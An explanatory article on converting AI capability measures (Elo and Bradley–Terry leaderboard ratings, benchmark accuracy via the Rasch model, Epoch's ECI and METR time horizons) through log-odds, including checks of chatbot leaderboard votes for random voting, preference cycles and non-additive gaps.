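# Converting between Elo ratings, benchmark accuracy and AI time horizons

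## The three scales and what it means to convert between them

Elo ratings, benchmark accuracy and time horizons are three common measures of how capable an AI model is. An Elo rating is based on contests in which people compare the answers of two models, and a model's rating rises when it wins. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. All three are based on a probability of success, though they are reported in different units (for example, 1,527 points, 88% and 110 minutes). Statisticians usually express such probabilities as log-odds, and converting one measure into another means converting it to log-odds first.

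Two charts show why converting between the scales is useful. The first uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single ability score that combines many benchmarks, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). The second chart tracks time horizons and comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a fit in which the recent doubling time is closer to 129 days. The first chart looks like steady improvement and the second like explosive growth,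 but both may well show the same progress on different scales.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1−p). A model that succeeds 80% of the time fails 20% of the time, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, and one unit on this scale is also called a logit.

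| Probability of success | Odds | Log-odds (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.4 |
| 88% | 7.3 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

Probabilities below one half have negative log-odds. For example, 20% has log-odds of −1.4, while 80% has log-odds of +1.4. Multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same number of logits, so doubling them always adds 0.69.

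Plotting probability against log-odds gives the logistic curve, p = 1/(1+e^(−x)), which is shaped like a flattened S. Far to the left, it is just above zero. It is steepest at log-odds of 0, where the probability is 50% and the slope is about 25 percentage points per logit. It then flattens, passing through 73%, 88% and 95% at one, two and three logits, and never reaches 100%. If a model gained one logit every year, its percentage score would therefore rise slowly, then fast, then slowly again. Because the curve is flatter near the top, a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the model's failures, is larger in logits (0.70) than a rise from 50% to 60% (0.41), which cuts them by a fifth.

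### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A model's chance of success depends on its ability and on the difficulty of the task or benchmark, both measured on the same log-odds scale. The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, so when the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 and a task has a difficulty of 1, the log-odds are 1, which is a 73% chance of success.

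That holds when each unit of ability yields one logit of success, which is not true of every test. Discrimination is the number of logits that a task or benchmark yields per unit of ability. At a discrimination of 2, the same one-unit gap gives two logits and an 88% chance; at 0.5 it gives only 62%. Epoch AI explains that when a benchmark in its index has a steep curve, a small gain in ability changes the score a lot and models soon reach the top. A shallow curve separates models over a wider range of ability, though less sharply at any one point.

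### The three measures

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, chaired a committee that the United States Chess Federation set up in 1959 to review how it rated its members. He devised a system, described in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978), that converts a difference in rating into an expected score and back. The American federation used it from 1960 and the World Chess Federation from 1970. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%, and this holds over the whole scale, from beginner to champion (University at Buffalo lecture notes). In log-odds terms, the opponent's rating serves as the difficulty.

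The research group LMSYS brought the method to chatbots in May 2023 when it launched Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site first used the chess procedure, which adjusts ratings after every game. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes each competitor has a fixed strength and fits all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that chess ratings weigh recent games more heavily because players improve and decline, whereas most language models stay the same, and that the site had the full history of votes. The switch hardly changed the average ratings but made the error margins much more trustworthy.

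The site, now called Arena, counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, according to its *FAQ*. Its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 ranked 427 models using 9.24 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the next model (Arena, 2026). On the chess convention, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, a 7-point lead means winning 51% of the votes. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,305, Gemini 4 Carbon should win only about 78%.

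Benchmark accuracy is simpler to compute but harder to compare. A score of 70% means little unless the difficulty of the questions is known, and a benchmark on which every leading model scores 97% barely distinguishes between them. Kwa and colleagues note that benchmarks are reaching this point increasingly quickly, so no single benchmark can compare a 2019 model with a 2025 model. One way around this is the ECI, for which Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty and slope from models that took several of the same tests, then combines the tests into a single scale with a wider range. The index requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out Elo-style leaderboards.

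The time horizon measures AI models by how long their tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from a multiple-choice question that takes a person seconds to a task that takes 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated times for the rest. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve predicts a 50% chance of success. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

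A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks faster than people do. A model also does not have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who knew the code well would often need less time. METR also warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

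### Order, interval and ratio scales

How far a conversion can go depends on the kind of scale each number is on. The usual classification, from the psychologist Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives only the order, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, and the ratio changes when the same temperatures are written as 68 °F and 50 °F. A ratio scale has a true zero, as do temperature measured from absolute zero and duration, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task.

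As a measure of ability, accuracy is safe to treat only as an ordinal scale. A model that scores 60% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but a gap of ten percentage points doesn't always represent the same difference in ability. Converting accuracy to log-odds gives an interval scale if the logistic curve fits the benchmark, an assumption that needs testing. Elo used Stevens's classification to class chess ratings as an interval scale. The 200-point width of a playing class and the rating of 2000 for a strong club player came from custom, and other numbers would have worked. Arena's numbers are also arbitrary. It multiplies its fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, which it calls a "purely cosmetic transformation".

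Time horizons are durations, so they have a ratio scale. Taking the natural logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences, so every doubling adds 0.69, whether it is from one minute to two or from one day to two. Measuring the horizon in hours instead of minutes subtracts 4.09 from every logarithm but doesn't change the differences between them. The logarithm of the horizon is therefore an interval scale, like Elo, and it makes sense to look for a straight-line conversion between the two.

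### Unit and zero point

A straight-line conversion between interval scales needs two numbers, one to convert the unit and one to shift the zero point. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, means multiplying by 1.8 and then adding 32. Rates of change need only the first number, so a kettle that heats by 10 °C a minute heats by 18 °F a minute at any starting temperature. Likewise, converting a growth rate from one AI measure to another requires only the unit conversion, while converting a level also requires the zero point.

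Epoch AI fixed the ECI's scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. At the index's launch, it observed that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. METR's own data give almost the same figure, so linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can be the same trend. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 5-point figure came from comparing the two measures.

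Comparing a trend's current rate with its own earlier rate requires no conversion between scales, because the unit cancels. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four metrics, including the ECI and METR's horizon, and found a clear acceleration in several around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that horizons used to grow about threefold a year and now grow about tenfold, which multiplies the number of doublings per year by 2.1. Epoch's figure for the ECI is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, a factor of 2.3. The two factors are close, though the 6-point figure describes a type of model and not strictly an earlier period.

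Converting levels is more delicate because it also requires a model with a known place on both scales. GPT-5 can serve as this anchor, with 150 points and a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Globaia, a website that charts the index, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. At 5 points per doubling, the 24 extra points make 4.8 doublings, which gives a horizon of about 64 hours. At 4 points per doubling the horizon would be 146 hours, and at 6 points it would be 37. All three figures are well beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, so METR cannot use its present tasks to tell which is nearest. The effect of an error in the points per doubling grows with the distance from the anchor, while a different anchor would multiply every converted horizon by the same factor.

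A careful conversion therefore goes through these steps:

1. Express ratings from contests and abilities from tests in the same unit, the logit.
2. Check that a leaderboard's votes behave as its rating model assumes.
3. Turn benchmark accuracies into log-odds, allowing for each benchmark's discrimination.
4. Fit the time horizon, and record how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
5. Check that difficulty really does rise in step with the logarithm of human time.
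6. Work out the conversion constant, such as Elo points per doubling of the horizon, and do it separately for each domain whose slope differs.
7. Match the zero points, if the aim is a level and not only a growth rate.
8. Convert the growth rates, and decide whether equal steps in log-odds deserve to count as equal gains in capability.

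## Putting Elo, Bradley–Terry and Rasch on one scale

Elo ratings come from chess, the Bradley–Terry model from comparing pairs of players or products, and the Rasch model from school and intelligence tests. All three are the same equation when written in log-odds, so multiplying a gap on one scale by a constant converts it to a gap on another.

### Three versions of one equation

In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), Ernst Zermelo set out to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength u and set the probability that player A beats player B at u_A/(u_A + u_B). A player of strength 3 therefore has a 75% chance of beating a player of strength 1. The odds that A beats B are u_A/u_B, so the log-odds are log u_A − log u_B.

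The statistician Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, points out that this work had little influence at first. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, perhaps without knowing of Zermelo's paper, and it now carries their names. They advised basing comparisons on the logarithms of the strengths, which lie on a linear scale, according to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*

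The statistician Georg Rasch modelled how people perform on test questions rather than against other people. *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (Rasch, 1961) summarises a model from his 1960 book. Each person has a positive number θ, each question has a positive number σ that is larger for easier questions, and the probability of a correct answer is θσ/(1 + θσ). The odds are θσ, so the log-odds are ln θ + ln σ. If ln θ is the person's ability and −ln σ is the question's difficulty, the log-odds equal ability minus difficulty.

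Elo began with a slightly different curve. He assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the player's average. Later in his book, he also derived a logistic version from the rule that odds multiply. If the odds are 3 to 1 that X beats Y, and 2 to 1 that Y beats Z, then they should be 6 to 1 that X beats Z. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so if rating differences are proportional to log-odds, the difference between X and Y plus the difference between Y and Z equals the difference between X and Z. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this rule alone is enough to produce the Bradley–Terry model.

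| Model | Probability of success | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | u_A/(u_A + u_B) | ln u_A − ln u_B |
| Elo, logistic version | 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)) | (R_A − R_B)/173.7 |
| Rasch | θσ/(1 + θσ) | ability − difficulty |

### Elo points per logit

The 400 in Elo's formula comes from custom and a numerical coincidence. On Elo's normal curve, a lead of one playing class, the customary 200 points, gives odds of 3.17 to 1, which is very close to the square root of 10 (3.16). He used the square root of 10 for the logistic version, so a lead of two classes, or 400 points, gives odds of exactly 10 to 1. The rest is a change of logarithm:

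rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(odds) = (400/ln 10) × ln(odds) = 173.7 × log-odds

The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, and 400/2.303 is 173.7, so one logit equals 173.7 Elo points. Odds of 2 to 1 equal 0.693 logits, or 120 Elo points.

| Elo lead | Logits | Odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 120 | 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
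| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

For example, the 222 points between Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B on Arena's leaderboard come to 1.28 logits.

The constant 173.7 applies only to the logistic version. The normal curve gives almost the same probabilities for small rating gaps, and at 400 points it gives 92% where the logistic curve gives 91%. At 800 points, the normal curve gives odds of about 430 to 1 (6.1 logits), while the logistic curve gives 100 to 1 (4.6 logits). Elo noted that large deviations are more common than the normal curve predicts and that the logistic curve describes tournament results better. Chatbot leaderboards that fit the Bradley–Terry model use the logistic curve, so 173.7 applies to them.

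### From test answers to contests

Benchmark answers can be turned into head-to-head contests between models. If models A and B both attempted a question and only one solved it, that model wins. If both solved it or both failed, the question is a tie and is dropped. Under the Rasch model, the wins then follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, however difficult the questions are. Hamilton and colleagues give the proof, which they credit to a 1978 paper by Andrich.

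Let a be A's odds of solving the question and b be B's odds. A solves it with probability a/(1 + a) and fails with probability 1/(1 + a), and likewise for B. If the two attempts are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- Only A solves it: a/((1 + a)(1 + b))
- Only B solves it: b/((1 + a)(1 + b))

Dividing the first by the second leaves a/b, which is the odds that the winner is A. In the Rasch model, a = e^(A's ability − difficulty) and b = e^(B's ability − difficulty). The difficulty cancels, which leaves

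a/b = e^(A's ability − B's ability)

The log-odds that A wins are therefore A's ability minus B's. The table shows what happens on an easy, a medium and a hard question when A has an ability of 2 and B has an ability of 1.

| Difficulty | A solves it | B solves it | Only A | Only B | A's share of wins | Elo gap if ties count as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 73% | 52 |
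| 1.5 | 62% | 38% | 38.7% | 14.3% | 73% | 87 |
| 4 | 12% | 5% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 73% | 25 |

A takes 73% of the wins at every difficulty, which corresponds to a gap of one logit, or 174 Elo points. Difficulty only affects how often there is a winner, which is on 53% of the medium questions and 16% of the hard ones. A very hard test therefore needs more questions to measure the same gap with the same precision.

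The last column shows why ties must be excluded. Leaderboards often count a tie as half a win for each side. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models on questions about scientific literature, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which studies ratings based on AI judges' verdicts, both do this. Applying the same rule to benchmark answers shrinks the 174-point gap to between 25 and 87 points and makes it depend on question difficulty again.

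The proof also requires that attempts be independent given ability and difficulty, and that every question have the same discrimination, which real benchmarks don't guarantee. It applies to contests decided by correct answers. People who vote for the better of two chatbot answers may care about things other than correctness, so a logit on a preference leaderboard may not measure the same ability as a logit on a test.

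*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, uses this conversion. It turns models' answers into pairwise wins, fits the Bradley–Terry model and multiplies the estimates by 400/ln 10. When all the models take the same questions, these ratings should rank them much as accuracy does, because model A has more wins than losses against model B exactly when A's total score is higher.

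The margins of error are less reliable. *DiagnosticIQ* has 5,180 questions of this kind, but they come from only 118 maintenance rules, and a model that gets one question about a rule right tends to get the others right too. The questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. A test that treated the questions as independent gave a p-value of 0.15 for the gap between the top two models. A test that compared the models rule by rule gave 0.51, which means that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about half the time. The margins of error on the ratings also treat the questions as independent, because they come from resampling questions rather than rules.

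### Why only differences have meaning

Adding 100 points to every Elo rating changes no prediction, because the differences stay the same. Multiplying every Bradley–Terry strength by 10, or adding one logit to every Rasch ability and difficulty, also leaves every prediction unchanged. Contest or test results can therefore determine only differences, and someone has to choose the zero point. Zermelo made his players' strengths add up to 100. According to Glickman, statisticians now usually make the logarithms of the strengths add up to zero. Rasch chose one test item as the reference point. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* puts its zero at 1,500 Elo points.

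Ratings from two leaderboards can therefore use the same unit and still not be comparable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which fits a separate set of ratings for each evaluator and group of contestants, warns that ratings from different arenas "cannot simply be subtracted". If one model has 1,300 points on one site and another has 1,250 on a second, the 50-point difference can't be interpreted until the two scales are linked through models that appear on both sites.

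Even within one leaderboard, every way of dividing the models into two groups must leave each group with at least one win against the other, or some of the estimated ratings will be infinite. For example, a higher rating always makes an unbeaten model's record more likely, so its estimated rating rises without limit. The same is true of a model that answers every question on a benchmark correctly. Software often avoids this by adding a small penalty for extreme strengths, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* does. The unbeaten model then gets a finite rating, but that rating depends partly on the penalty the analyst chose.

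### Why the total score is enough

Under the Rasch model, the number of questions an AI model solves is a sufficient statistic for its ability, which means that knowing which questions it solved adds no information about its ability. This is because each correct answer contributes one factor of θ to the probability of the whole set of answers. For example, the probability of any set with two correct answers contains θ², so θ cancels in the ratio of any two of these probabilities.

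If a model solves exactly one of three questions with difficulties of −1.39, 0 and 1.39, there is a 76% chance that it was the easiest, a 19% chance that it was the middle one and a 5% chance that it was the hardest. These probabilities are the same for weak and strong models, so knowing which question a model solved gives no further information about its ability.

The estimated ability is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. With one correct answer out of three, that value is −0.90, where the chances of solving the questions are 62%, 29% and 9%, which add up to one. A model that solves only the hardest question gets the same estimate as one that solves only the easiest, because in the Rasch model the extra credit for solving a harder question is exactly offset by the extra penalty for failing easier ones.

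The same reasoning lets an analyst estimate a question's difficulty from the number of models that solved it. Rasch also showed that, under the Rasch model, all tables of answers with the same totals for each model and question are equally likely. An analyst can therefore test the Rasch model by looking for patterns that this makes unlikely, such as a question that is relatively hard for strong models but relatively easy for weak ones.

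If we know who played whom, the number of wins each player has is enough to estimate their strength. Hamilton and colleagues also show that this is true only of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If all three results were reversed, each player would still have one win. Win totals are therefore enough only if both cycles are equally likely, which requires odds to multiply as in Elo's rule. Totals still can't be compared directly when AI models faced different opponents or questions, since 60% on an easy test may show less ability than 50% on a hard one.

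### Updating ratings and fitting them

Elo's procedure for chess changes a player's rating after each event:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets the size of the step. When Elo wrote his book, the World Chess Federation used 10 and the United States Chess Federation used 32. With a K of 32, the winner of a game between equally rated players gains 16 points. A player gains only 3 points by beating someone rated 400 points lower, and drops 29 by losing to them.

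A maximum-likelihood fit uses all the games at once and finds the ratings that make the results most probable. At those ratings, each player's expected number of wins equals their actual number, as in the three-question example.

Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that each Elo update is a small step towards the maximum-likelihood ratings, based on a single result. This holds exactly only when the expected score comes from the logistic curve. One result can move a rating by at most K/173.7 logits, which is 0.18 logits when K is 32.

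One difference is that Elo ratings never settle if the step size, K, is fixed, because an upset after 10,000 games moves them as far as the same upset would have at the start. Even so, *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) finds that Elo's method estimates the true strengths at a rate competitive with the best alternatives. A smaller K makes the ratings steadier but slower to reach the right level. *CoArena* (2026), a leaderboard for AI agents, therefore starts each agent with a K of 48 and lowers it towards 12 as the agent completes more contests.

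The order of the games also matters. Suppose that A and B both start at 1,500 points with a K of 32, and A wins the first ten games and loses the next ten. A ends up about 130 points behind B, although each has won ten games. If the order were reversed, A would end up about 130 points ahead. A maximum-likelihood fit gives them equal ratings in both cases.

For AI models that don't change, this dependence on order only adds error. *SciArena* fits the Bradley–Terry model for this reason, and *CoArena* reports both kinds of rating but treats the fitted one as official.

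The errors in running ratings also affect the conversion to logits. Szczecinski finds that the scale used to turn ratings back into probabilities needs adjusting for these errors, and that the ratings of most men's national football teams had not settled even after six years of matches. The figure of 173.7 points per logit is therefore safest for ratings fitted to all the results at once.

### Linear Elo growth is exponential growth in strength

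A model's Bradley–Terry strength doubles with every 120 Elo points it gains and grows tenfold with every 400. If its rating rises by 100 points a year, its strength doubles about every 14 months and grows tenfold in four years. Strength therefore grows exponentially when Elo rises at a constant rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in a reply to Jacob Hilton's post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. He compares strength to the number of tickets a player has in a hat. The owner of a randomly drawn ticket wins, so a player with twice as many tickets as their opponent has odds of 2 to 1. An Elo rating is the base-10 logarithm of the number of tickets, multiplied by 400, plus a constant such as 1,200. Ord considers the base, multiplier and constant arbitrary and thinks strength is the more natural measure.

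Hilton's post includes a similar example from research on the board game Hex. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computing power wins two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 120 Elo points. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would grow about a hundredfold each decade, while the rating would rise linearly by about 800 points.

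Bradley and Terry preferred logarithms for comparing competitors, while Ord prefers the strengths themselves. Both scales contain the same information, and we can't tell from either whether equal steps are equal gains in capability. Strength resembles the time horizon in that ratios are meaningful on both scales and steady growth in log-odds can appear as repeated doubling. But doubling strength always adds 0.69 logits, while the number of logits added by doubling the time horizon has to be measured from how models perform on longer and shorter tasks.

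## Checking a preference leaderboard before converting its ratings

One logit equals 173.7 Elo points only if the votes behind a leaderboard follow the Bradley–Terry model. Votes can depart from it in three ways: some may be guesses, voters may prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, and the gaps from A to B and from B to C may not sum to the gap from A to C. Most of the evidence on all three comes from Arena, known for a time as LMArena.

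### How Arena turns votes into ratings

In an Arena battle, users can declare a tie instead of choosing a winner. Since May 2026, the leaderboards have also counted votes from direct chat, where users normally talk to a single model. Arena turns 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates ratings. It caps votes from the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of the total. It also drops conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to (under 4%), and votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily.

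Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting log-odds, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source leaderboard software, also gives more weight to battles between models that appear less often. A tie counts as half a win for each model, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) note in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*.

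Voters tend to like long, well-formatted answers, so Arena offers leaderboards with style control, which add a term to the regression for each feature of style:

log-odds that A wins = A's score − B's score + γ × style difference

The style difference for length is A's length minus B's, divided by their sum. Answers of 520 and 500 words differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 words by 0.33. The regression estimates γ, the effect of style on votes, together with the scores. The first version controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists, and length had the largest effect. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up.

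Li and colleagues warn that style control can also remove real differences in quality. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, and the regression can't fully separate length from quality. The direct-chat votes needed two more terms, because voters favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

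LMArena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out the site's rules, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. That many votes would give a margin of error of about ±22 points if there were no ties and the opponents were of similar, well-measured strength. The site therefore publishes each model's rank with a rank spread, the range of ranks the model could hold given all the models' margins of error. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied.

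A single conversion shouldn't mix ratings with and without style control. The same applies to two newer kinds of ranking from July 2026. One adjusts Arena's scores for factual accuracy, and the other, AutoEvals, replaces direct votes with verdicts from AI models trained on past votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*.

### Random votes

Suppose that a share e of voters choose at random, because they are careless or click the wrong button. Random votes split evenly, so

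observed win rate = e/2 + (1 − e) × true win rate

If 20% of votes are random, a model that every attentive voter prefers wins only 90% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 382 Elo points, the largest that can be measured head to head. A true gap of 400 points means a win rate of 90.9%, which random votes reduce to 82.7%, or a measured gap of 272 points.

| True gap | 10% random votes | 20% random votes | 40% random votes |
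|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 90 | 79 | 59 |
| 200 points | 176 | 154 | 112 |
| 400 points | 327 | 272 | 187 |
| 800 points | 481 | 367 | 234 |
| Largest possible | 512 | 382 | 241 |

Random votes shrink large rating gaps proportionally more than small ones, so multiplying every rating by a constant doesn't correct the error. The gap between two distant models shrinks less if they are linked through a chain of closely rated opponents. With 20% random votes, eight steps of 100 points would appear as 79 points each and add up to about 634, but the two models at the ends would appear only 367 points apart if they met directly. The rating gap on the leaderboard therefore depends partly on which models met.

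Evaluators can estimate e, the share of votes cast at random, by including some pairs in which one answer is plainly broken. If 5% of votes go to the broken answer, about 10% of votes are random. The true win rate is then the observed rate minus e/2, all divided by 1 − e. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a similar term to four AI judges and found random choices in 0% to 7% of cases. At 7%, a 400-point gap would appear as 347 points. Those figures don't measure how often Arena's human voters choose at random.

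### Easy prompts and hidden differences

Easy prompts have the same effect as careless voters. If both models answer a fifth of the prompts equally well, the votes on those prompts split evenly. The formula is the same, with e as the share of prompts that are too easy.

This share is probably larger for two strong models than for a strong and a weak one, so easy prompts compress ratings most at the top of the leaderboard. It may also grow over time. If models improve but users keep asking the same questions, Elo growth will slow even if ability keeps rising at the same rate.

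Arena also reports that models are further apart on its Expert category than on its broader Hard category. The Expert category contains the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most specific knowledge and reasoning, and the Hard category includes about a third of all prompts.

Voters may also fail to notice a difference that matters. For example, if one of two long proofs contains a subtle error, a voter who misses it will choose more or less at random. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small gap in strength.

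In Xing's model, the log-odds of a vote equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the voter's attention, plus a term for habits such as preferring the first answer. Halving attention halves the measured rating gap, so 400 points would appear as 200. If attention is the same for every pair, this only changes the unit, and a conversion constant estimated from the same leaderboard will account for it. If it varies between pairs, the votes may not fit any set of ratings.

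More votes give a more precise estimate of the compressed gap, not of the true gap. Halving attention also quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better.

### Cycles

*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that ratings fitted to all the votes converge on the true strengths when such strengths exist. They may not exist, for example because preferences are intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that model A beats model B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. No set of ratings can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match.

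Each of these wins contributes 0.41 logits, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to 1.22. Rating differences around any cycle sum to zero, because the cycle ends where it began. Xing proves that ratings can reproduce the win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero.

AI judges produce cycles quite often on single questions. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare answers from four trios of models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a widely used chatbot test. They counted how often a judge's preferences contradicted each other.

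| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One strong model, two similar weaker ones | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar strong models, one weaker | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each of three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not do much better. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when its preferences didn't depend on the order of the answers, so position bias is only part of the explanation.

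Most of these contradictions cancel out over many questions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts for 20 models, no three models formed a cycle. A few cycles appeared when they showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair of answers in only one, randomly chosen order.

Human votes also contain cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds one in early Arena data among three small models (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy), though one model in the dataset still beats all the others. Chance can easily produce a cycle among models of similar strength, but Xing finds more circularity in Arena votes than chance would explain.

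Preference cycles seem to matter little for prediction. Bakshi and colleagues used held-out Arena votes to test statistical models that can represent cycles. These models improved on plain Bradley–Terry predictions by about 0.02% at most, and did worse on pairs that were absent from the training data.

Failing to find a cycle doesn't prove there are none, because there may be too few votes to detect one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) proposes a test that assumes a cycle exists unless there is enough evidence to reject it. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A wins at least half its votes against B, and B wins at least half against C, then A wins at least half against C. With three models and 100 votes per pair, the top model would need at least 61 votes against the bottom one for the ranking to pass. Leading chatbots are often closer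 than that. The test also requires the same number of votes for every pair, which Arena doesn't have.

### Gaps that don't add up

A leaderboard with no cycles can still mislead. Elo also assumes additivity, which means that rating gaps add up along a chain of models and the corresponding odds multiply. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games with a clear order in which Elo can rank the players incorrectly.

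Suppose player 1 beats both other players 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best, since they beat everyone. But if each pair plays 100 games, player 2 wins 140 and player 1 wins 110. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the players by these totals, so it rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 55% | 39% |
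| Player 1 against player 3 | 55% | 71% |
| Player 2 against player 3 | 95% | 79% |

The ranking also depends on how often each pair plays. If players 1 and 2 met more than four times as often as the other pairs, player 1 would rank first, although no win rate had changed. Arena's claim that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs holds only if gaps add up. Xing shows that when they don't, the fitted ratings are a compromise that depends on how much weight each pair gets.

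Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The log-odds of a win are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies, so the same difference in strength can produce a win rate near 50% for one pair and a much higher one for another. In tests on many games, this model predicted unseen results better than Elo. They found chess to be more transitive than the video game StarCraft II.

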